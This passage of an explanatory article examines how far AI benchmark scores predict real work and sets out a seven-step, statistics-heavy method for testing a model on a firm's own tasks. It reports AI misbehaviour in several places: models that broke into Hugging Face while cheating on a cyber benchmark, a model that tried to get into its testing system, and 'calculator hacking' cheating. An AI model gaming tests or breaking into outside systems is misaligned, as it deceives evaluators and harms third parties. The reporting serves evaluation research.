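This improvement over the average score came from a linear method, which multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Zhu also tried two *tree-based* methods, which repeatedly split the configurations into groups at thresholds, such as an average score above 60%. With these, the three factors predicted worse than the simple average on all four benchmarks. The error rose by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other, about five or six times the gain from the linear method. Zhu relies more on the linear result because linear methods fitted best and 96 configurations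 are few for a tree-based method. That is reasonable, but Zhu didn't specify in the advance plan which method would decide the question.

With the linear method, the three factors also reduced the error on the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, slightly more than on the four economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the results don't show whether academic tests alone can predict the economic ones. Hiding all four at once would test this, but Zhu hasn't done it.

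Even a perfect result would only show that scores can predict other benchmark scores. GDPval rates models by comparing their answers on set assignments, so an accurate forecast of that rating isn't a forecast of how many of a firm's reports its clients will accept. Zhu doesn't answer that question either.

### Why scores rise together

Children with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Benchmark scores could be correlated for a similar reason. If newer models are better at both law and chemistry, the two scores will rise together over time even if neither skill helps with the other.

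You can test this by comparing models of the same age, as Zhu's adjustment for release date roughly does. Release date explained about half the variation in the first factor. After the adjustment, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But one factor still dominated, which suggests that time isn't the whole explanation. The adjustment removes only a straight-line trend, and it removes genuine progress along with anything else that changed over time.

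This matters to a buyer, who usually chooses between models of about the same age. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across all models, and release date explains half the variation in each. Among models released at the same time, the correlation would be

(0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58

so a high score on one would be a weaker guide to the other than the published correlation suggests.

Developers may also be improving every field at once by working on each one separately. In his post for Epoch AI, Burnham gives the example of a company that gets new training data for each field before every release. Comparing models of the same age can't rule this out, because a company with a large budget can buy better data for law, chemistry and coding in the same month.

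Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from a secret game, although on this explanation they shouldn't improve much at things nobody trains them for. That is some evidence for an ability that carries over between fields, whether it comes from size, better reasoning or something else. Burnham suggests that this ability may depend largely on how long a model can keep up a coherent line of thought. But Claude and Gemini have different strengths, which suggests that developers' priorities matter too. Both explanations are probably partly right, and correlations alone can't show how much each contributes. A better test would be to train a model further in one field and measure how much it improves in the others.

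How far to trust a general index on unfamiliar work depends on why scores correlate. If a shared ability produces the correlation, a model with a better index score should usually do better on a company's own paperwork. If the correlation comes from developers' separate efforts on different kinds of task, the model may do no better on that paperwork unless some developer has worked on that kind of task.

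### Checks against real outcomes

A score could predict which of two models will do better at real work, how well each will do, or how fast models will improve. A score that predicts one of these may not predict the others. Zhu mentions a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

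METR's study of software maintainers comes closest to directly checking scores against accepted work. The scores were about 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and didn't reflect the lower quality of GPT-5's code. The evidence on trends was too noisy to be conclusive. With only five models, the correlation between score and acceptance would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

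Productivity trials are even harder to connect with scores. Each usually tests whatever tools are current, so it provides a single data point on how scores relate to productivity. METR's two trials with developers found a slowdown and then signs of a speed-up, as you would expect from rising scores, but too much else changed between the trials to attribute the difference to better models alone. A trial that randomly assigned people stronger or weaker models at the same time would be much more informative.

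Burnham hopes that a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index might one day translate into a certain amount of revenue, but he offers no estimate. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Zhu compares scores with revenue or adoption. The evidence for a link would be stronger if it showed that customers move to a product when its scores improve relative to its rivals', after allowing for price and advertising. A chart showing that scores have risen along with revenue or adoption would not be enough, because almost anything that has grown in recent years would correlate with the index.

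Forecasting a trend is difficult even when the outcome is another benchmark score. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because models that reason at length before answering arrived. They also built a method for detecting when progress speeds up. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

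### Did cyber benchmarks foreshadow the Hugging Face attack?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

The next day, Alexander Barry argued in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody should have been surprised that the models were able to do this. His evidence came from several independent tests:

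- The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network. It estimated that the attacks would take human experts several working days.
- Irregular, which specialises in testing cyber skills, had found that Sol discovered several unknown vulnerabilities in real software and mobile devices.
- On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can take control of a web browser, Mythos had once built an attack that was more reliable than the best human attempts.

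In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, Barry puts the claim more narrowly. He thinks the attack required no jump beyond the skills people already knew Mythos 5 and Sol had.

The argument is persuasive about capability. The tests required models to find vulnerabilities and combine them, as the attackers did, and success means much the same thing in a simulated network as in a real one. An unreliable skill may also be enough for an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Office work differs on both points, so the case can give only limited support to benchmarks in general.

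But Barry made the argument after the event. He doesn't cite an earlier forecast that gave a probability or a date, and he accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict. One incident also can't show how often a high cyber score is followed by a real attack. Most of the scores measured whether a model could break into a system when asked, not whether it would attack another company to cheat on a test. The AI Security Institute had seen a hint of such behavior when a model responded to an impossible task by trying to get into the testing system. The post is one person's view, as Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter makes clear about all its posts.

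Epoch AI cites the rising number of serious software vulnerabilities disclosed as another sign that models' cyber skills matter outside tests. The rise fits the benchmark results, but the number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities and what tools they can use.

The timing would have been much harder to predict, because Mythos and Sol were far above the previous trend on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for cyber skills. Someone extending that trend would have expected an attack like this later than it came, but would have known the new models were capable of it after seeing their results.

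## How to diagnose a gap

A company that wants a model for one job can test the model on its own work instead of relying on how well benchmark scores predict outcomes in general. The procedure has seven steps, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a team can stop as soon as the answer is clear enough for its decision.

A hypothetical firm's staff submit 4,000 expense reports a month. The firm's finance team is considering a model that scores 90% on mathematical reasoning.

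### 1. State the claim

To check a claim about a model, the firm needs it to specify the system, the tasks, the standard and the rate. For example, the firm could check the claim that, with its prompt and policy database, the model will reach a verdict that finance accepts on at least 85% of the expense reports staff submit next quarter. It could not check "the model is good at mathematics" against those reports. Expensive mistakes need a separate claim, such as that the model will approve no more than one in 500 reports that break the rules.

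Mondal and Bhardwaj begin by listing everyone the system affects and what each group wants from it. For their invented coding assistant, the list includes engineers, managers and the people who use the finished software. At the expenses firm, finance wants few wrong approvals and employees want to be reimbursed quickly. A model that queries every taxi receipt might please finance but anger employees by delaying their reimbursement.

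The team should also decide in advance which results would change its mind. If it would buy the model at 85% but not at 75%, it needs a test that can tell those rates apart, but it can skip the test if it would buy at either rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly sets the largest difference that would count as no real change before any data come in.

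### 2. List the differences and try a few tasks

The four-part split into tasks, set-up, scoring and people works as a checklist of what may cause a gap. The firm's receipts are photographs and the notes on them are vague (tasks). The model has to look up the travel policy (set-up). Finance wants a reason that the employee will understand (scoring), and the employee can answer a query (people). The effects of these differences are guesses until somebody tries the model, and an afternoon of trying it is enough to improve them.

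In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho describes a trial of this size. He picked three tasks, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it. He judged the results by whether he would use them.

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official ones, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing settings.
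- **Writing an article from survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5's draft left out graphs and some of the survey questions. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch.
- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to the Substack newsletter site and Epoch AI's own website.** This takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

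The trial showed that these systems failed at these tasks with Ho's usual level of effort, and it revealed faults that would be hard to predict. A team that had seen that cursor would take away the agent's permission to publish before continuing.

The trial can't establish a success rate. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of Ho's work, three failures out of three would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. In fact, he chose tasks that he expected to be hard. He was the only judge, he knew that an AI had done the work, and he says that other people might get more out of the same tools. The models are also at least eight months old. He gave AI an even chance of managing each task at some point between late 2027 and early 2029, but those dates are his judgement rather than a result of the trial.

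### 3. Sample real tasks

The tasks should come from the work itself, here the finance inbox, rather than from employees' past chats with an AI. Chats are a good source when a firm is replacing one model with another, but they leave out every job that nobody thought of giving to a model, so they are a poor source when a firm wants to hand over new work. Each task should contain only what was available when the request arrived, because the model can copy finance's decision if the file still includes it.

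A random sample keeps the mix of the real work, including its repetition. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built a test from queries to its internal AI platform, which receives about 100,000 a month. Uniform random sampling kept many near-duplicates, while methods that selected for variety distorted the mix of services the queries came from. If a fifth of the firm's reports are the same monthly phone bill, the team can mark a few of them and use the reweighting formula to give them a combined weight of one fifth.

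The sample should also cover more than one week. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tracked how often the company's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the hidden instructions may explain some of that variation.

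Expense reports contain names, bank details and sometimes medical bills. Software can remove much of this, but OpenAI (2026) describes Privacy Filter, a small model that detects personal data, as a component of larger privacy workflows. The firm still has to limit who sees the sample and decide when to delete it. Removing data can also change the task. If the filter replaces every name with the same placeholder, the model being tested can no longer detect that one employee has claimed for the same dinner twice, so it is better to give each person an invented name and use it throughout.

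Privacy rules limit which tasks can be sampled. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and programmers' traffic, and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best represent the remaining conversations. A firm that excludes medical bills from its sample should count them so that it knows what share of its work the test doesn't cover.

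Outsiders have a harder time because they generally can't see real conversations with OpenAI's models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### 4. Change one difference at a time

The symptoms suggest which difference to examine first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
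|---|---|---|
| The score drops when somebody rewords the test tasks | The model memorised the originals, or the new wording is harder | Write new tasks of the same kind and reword those too. A drop on the old tasks alone points to memorisation |
| The model does well on tidy tasks and badly on real requests | Real requests leave out details | Add the missing details to the same requests, one kind at a time |
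| Outputs pass the automatic marking but users reject them | The marking ignores something users want | Have experts mark passing outputs without knowing who wrote them, with some human work mixed in |
| Outputs fail the marking but look right | The marking is too strict, or the software can't find the answer | Have experts mark a random sample of the failures |
| The model works in its developer's app but not in the company's software | Memory, tools or length limits differ | Run the same tasks in both |
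| A request succeeds one day and fails the next | The model is erratic, or the provider changed something | Run each task several times in one day, then again a week later |
| The answers are right but people still make wrong decisions | Users misread or ignore the answers | Check whether the right answer appeared in the conversation, then run a trial with users |
| The average is good but one department complains | That department has different tasks or standards | Draw a larger sample from that department |
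| Results get worse although nobody changed the system | New kinds of request, or an unannounced change to the service | Rerun a fixed set of old tasks. If they pass as often as before, look at the new requests |

The expenses firm suspects vague notes. It takes 100 real reports, has staff complete the notes on a copy of each, and runs the model on both versions with everything else the same:

| | Passes with original notes | Fails with original notes |
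|---|---|---|
| **Passes with complete notes** | 57 | 27 |
| **Fails with complete notes** | 3 | 13 |

The model passes 84 reports with complete notes and 60 with the original ones, a difference of 24 points. Only the 30 reports on which the results disagree affect this difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error of such a *paired comparison*. For results that are simply pass or fail, it becomes

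SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / (n − 1) )

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement (27 and 3) and n is the number of tasks. That gives √(0.2424/99), or about 4.9 points, and a 95% interval of about 14 to 34 points. Had the firm used a different 100 reports for each version, the standard error would have been about 6.1. Using the same tasks helps because a report that is hard with one set of notes is usually hard with the other.

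The vague notes clearly matter, but a test with 100 tasks can't reliably detect much smaller effects. If the two versions disagree on 30% of tasks, the true difference has to be about 15 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. The test would detect a true difference of 5 points only about 15% of the time, and would need about 930 tasks to detect it 80% of the time. If the firm finds no significant difference, it still can't conclude that the two versions are equally good, because the margin of error would be almost 11 points either way.

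Estimates for parts of the work are even less precise. If 20 of the reports come from the sales team, the margin of error on the difference for that team is about 22 points. If the model wrongly approves none of the 100 reports, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be 3%.

Running each task several times helps when the model's answers vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a difference between two typical models has to be to reach significance on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. The difference has to be about 11 points if you treat the two sets of results as separate samples, 8 if you pair them by task, and 2 to 4 if you also average over many answers to each task. Repeats don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so at some point only new tasks help. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its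 answers vary less, because that tests a different set-up from the one in use.

Three precautions cost little:

- **Run the same version twice.** The true difference is then zero, so any disagreement comes from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind. If two identical runs disagree on 20 reports out of 100, chance can account for a good part of the 30 disagreements above, though not for 27 of them going the same way.
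- **Count related tasks as a group.** Ten reports from one employee share that employee's habits and give less information than ten from different people. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.
- **Use a formula made for small samples.** Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars tend to be much too small with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If two versions agreed on all 100 reports, the formula above would give a standard error of zero, as if the firm had proved them identical. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary task to each kind of disagreement, which gives a margin of 2.7 points in that case and hardly changes the interval for the vague notes.

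Luck is a bigger problem when you compare many versions at once. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran eight prompts on 120 customer support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random. Someone who picked the prompt with the highest score on those 20 would have chosen a worse one 43% of the time.

Williams and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out why their forecasts went wrong. To predict how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, they had it write the next reply in old conversations with GPT-5.2. This differs from real use because the conversations belong to another model and the test software imitates ChatGPT's tools imperfectly. So they also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own later ChatGPT conversations. Comparing the new replies with the originals isolates the effect of the software, and comparing the two test runs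 isolates the effect of the conversations.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from the software. If it had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate. A team that blamed the old conversations would have collected newer ones, with little effect on the largest errors.

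### 5. Have qualified people mark a random sample

The people who would accept or reject the work in practice should grade it blind, with some finished human work mixed in, as in METR's study of maintainers. They also need to agree on what they are grading. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* recommends giving human and automatic graders the same reference answer for tasks such as extracting information. On open-ended tasks such as summaries, it found that human and automatic graders weigh different criteria.

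Experts rarely have time to mark everything. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates: a few human marks give a noisy estimate, and a great many marks from a model give a biased one. The solution is to use the human marks to measure the bias and then subtract it:

estimate = average automatic mark + average of (human mark − automatic mark)

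The first average covers the large set that only the automatic marker has marked, and the second covers the sample that people have also marked. This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for many kinds of estimate in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They point out that survey statisticians have long used the same estimator for averages.

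Suppose the expenses firm runs the model on 1,100 reports and finance staff mark a random 100 of its verdicts. They accept 60, while the automatic marker passes 74 of the same 100. It passes 70% of the other 1,000. The estimate is

70% + (60% − 74%) = 56%

and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(v_d/n + v_a/N) = 1.96 × √(0.16/100 + 0.21/1,000) ≈ 8.3 points

Here n and N are the sizes of the two sets, v_d is the variance of the human-minus-automatic differences, and v_a is the variance of the automatic marks. The value of v_d assumes that the automatic marker passed 16 verdicts that people rejected and failed 2 that they accepted. The 100 human marks alone would give 60%, with a margin of 9.6 points.

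That is a modest gain for 1,000 extra marks, and a million more would reduce the margin only to 7.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human marks, so the firm needs more human marks or a better automatic marker. If the human and automatic markers had disagreed on 6 verdicts instead of 18, the margin would be about 5.5 points, which is about what 300 human marks alone would give.

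The method has conditions:

- **The human sample must be random and come from the same set of outputs.** If finance marks only the verdicts it finds suspicious, the correction describes suspicious verdicts.
- **Nobody may have tuned the automatic marker on the outputs in the sample.** *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow. Arawjo counts even reading through the disagreements and adjusting the marker's prompt.
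- **There must be enough human marks.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version under comparison, and the software that accompanies the paper gives no result below 15.
- **The human marks must represent the right standard.** The correction pulls the automatic marks towards whatever the people in the sample decided, including their mistakes.

The method stays valid if the automatic marker is inaccurate, but it can then be less precise than using the human marks alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better only 68.34% of the time. If each answer wins about half the time, the human marks have a variance of 0.25, while the differences between human and automatic marks have a variance of about 0.32. The basic correction would therefore make the interval wider. *PPI++* (2023) solves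 this by giving the automatic marks less weight when they are less accurate.

With the best weight, n human marks are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where N is now the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between human and automatic marks. In the expenses example ρ² is 0.40, so the 100 human marks would be worth about 157. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a marker below about 0.2 not worth using.

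The correction is needed even when the marker agrees well with people, because the marker may still be biased against one of the two versions. Arawjo gives a simulated example in which a student adds instructions to make a chatbot's feedback plainer. A model marks 60 pairs of answers, each answer out of 25, and the marks show no clear difference (−0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98). The model's agreement with human marks is high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it favours long answers, and the plainer ones are shorter. After the correction, which used 15 human marks for each version, the new instructions are better by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5. Because the bias can differ between versions, people should mark the same tasks under both.

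### 6. Run a limited trial with users

Only a trial with users can measure what people do with the answers. The firm might give the model to a random half of its finance staff for a month, or send the model a random half of the reports. It should compare outcomes that matter to the claim it is testing, such as correct payments and hours of work. It should also make sure the model can't pay anybody without approval.

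A trial needs more data than a paired test because each report goes through only one version of the process. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted verdicts from 50% to 60%, a trial needs about 385 reports for each version. A paired test needs about 230 tasks in total if the versions disagree on 30% of them. If the firm assigns people rather than reports to each version, it also has to treat each person's reports as a group, and ten people per version may be too few however many reports they handle.

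If employees already rely on AI, some will refuse to work without it, as METR found in its second trial with developers. The firm can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning one of two models, so that nobody has to work without AI. This doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, but a firm that has already decided to use AI mostly needs to know which model to buy.

### 7. Keep measuring after release

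The team should write down the success rate it expects before launch, then measure the actual rate in the same way afterwards. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 and compared them with the real rates. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Across this and earlier releases, when a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

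They also compared their forecasts with the much simpler forecast that nothing would change. On GPT-5.4, their method came closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better overall, largely because many rates barely changed. When a company replaces one version of a model with the next, an expensive test should have to predict the new version's success rate better than last month's rate does.

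The expenses firm could have finance mark 50 random verdicts a month. At a success rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 10 points for one month and 6 for a quarter, so a single bad month is weak evidence of a decline. Rerunning the 100 original reports at the same time helps separate a change in the service from a change in what employees submit. The firm should keep those reports away from anyone who adjusts the prompt, or the system's accuracy will gradually improve on those reports alone.

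### What each kind of field evidence costs

**Logs** take little effort to collect and cover everything people did, but people choose which model to use for which requests, so a model's success rate depends partly on the requests it gets. Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the requests staff send to the newer model are hard, and 80% of those they send to the older one are easy, the success rates in the logs will be 58% for the newer model and 82% for the older one. Comparing the models separately on easy and hard requests would fix this, provided that the logs record difficulty.

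In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) propose a way to compare models when the logs come from users who chose which model to use. A team first runs a small experiment that assigns models at random, to learn how users judge outputs from a model they didn't choose. It then replays stored requests through each model and uses the experiment's results to score the new outputs. The logs only make the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the method works under certain assumptions, including that each request gets a single answer with no follow-up. They tested it on summaries and code, using stored outputs and simulated model choices, and found that no single way of combining the data was always best.

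**A silent parallel run** sends real requests to the new model as they arrive but shows users only the old model's answers. Doing this for one request in 20 adds roughly 5% to the computing bill if the two models cost the same, plus the cost of grading the answers. The replay method that Williams and colleagues used on about 1.3 million conversations is similar but uses recorded requests. Both methods avoid putting users at risk, but they can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. Agents are harder to test this way because the silent model must not take real actions, such as sending a second refund, so somebody has to simulate the payment system's replies.

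**Randomised trials** remove the bias caused by people's choices, as long as participants stay in the trial and don't hold back tasks. In METR's first trial, the developers' pay alone came to roughly $74,000. METR expects such trials to get more expensive as AI improves, because tasks assigned to be done without AI will take relatively longer.

**Surveys** can cover things that logs don't record, such as which jobs people have stopped giving to the model. METR paid about 70% of its 349 respondents an average of $200 each, or about $49,000 in total, though it calls surveys cheap. A company that surveys its own employees pays only for their time. The answers may be badly wrong, as they were when developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed. METR suggests asking managers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work.

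| Method | Cost | Main bias | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Low if the records exist | People choose the tasks and the model | One company's pull requests, which doubled per developer in about a year |
| Silent parallel run or replay | Computing and marking | No user reactions, and imitation tools | Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT |
| Randomised trial | High | Refusals, withheld tasks and dropouts | METR's 16 developers, who took 19% longer with AI |
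| Survey | Usually low | Faulty self-assessment and few replies | The same developers, who thought AI had saved them 20% |

The value of a trial depends on how likely it is to prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose the expenses firm thinks there is a 70% chance that the model would save it $200,000 and a 30% chance that it would lose $300,000. Without a trial, the firm would go ahead, because its expected gain is $50,000. A perfectly accurate trial would let it avoid the loss, so it would be worth up to 0.3 × $300,000 = $90,000. A real trial is less reliable and therefore worth less. If the firm could start with 5% of its reports and switch the model off within a week, a mistake would cost far less than $300,000, and a gradual launch with careful marking would probably be better value than a trial.
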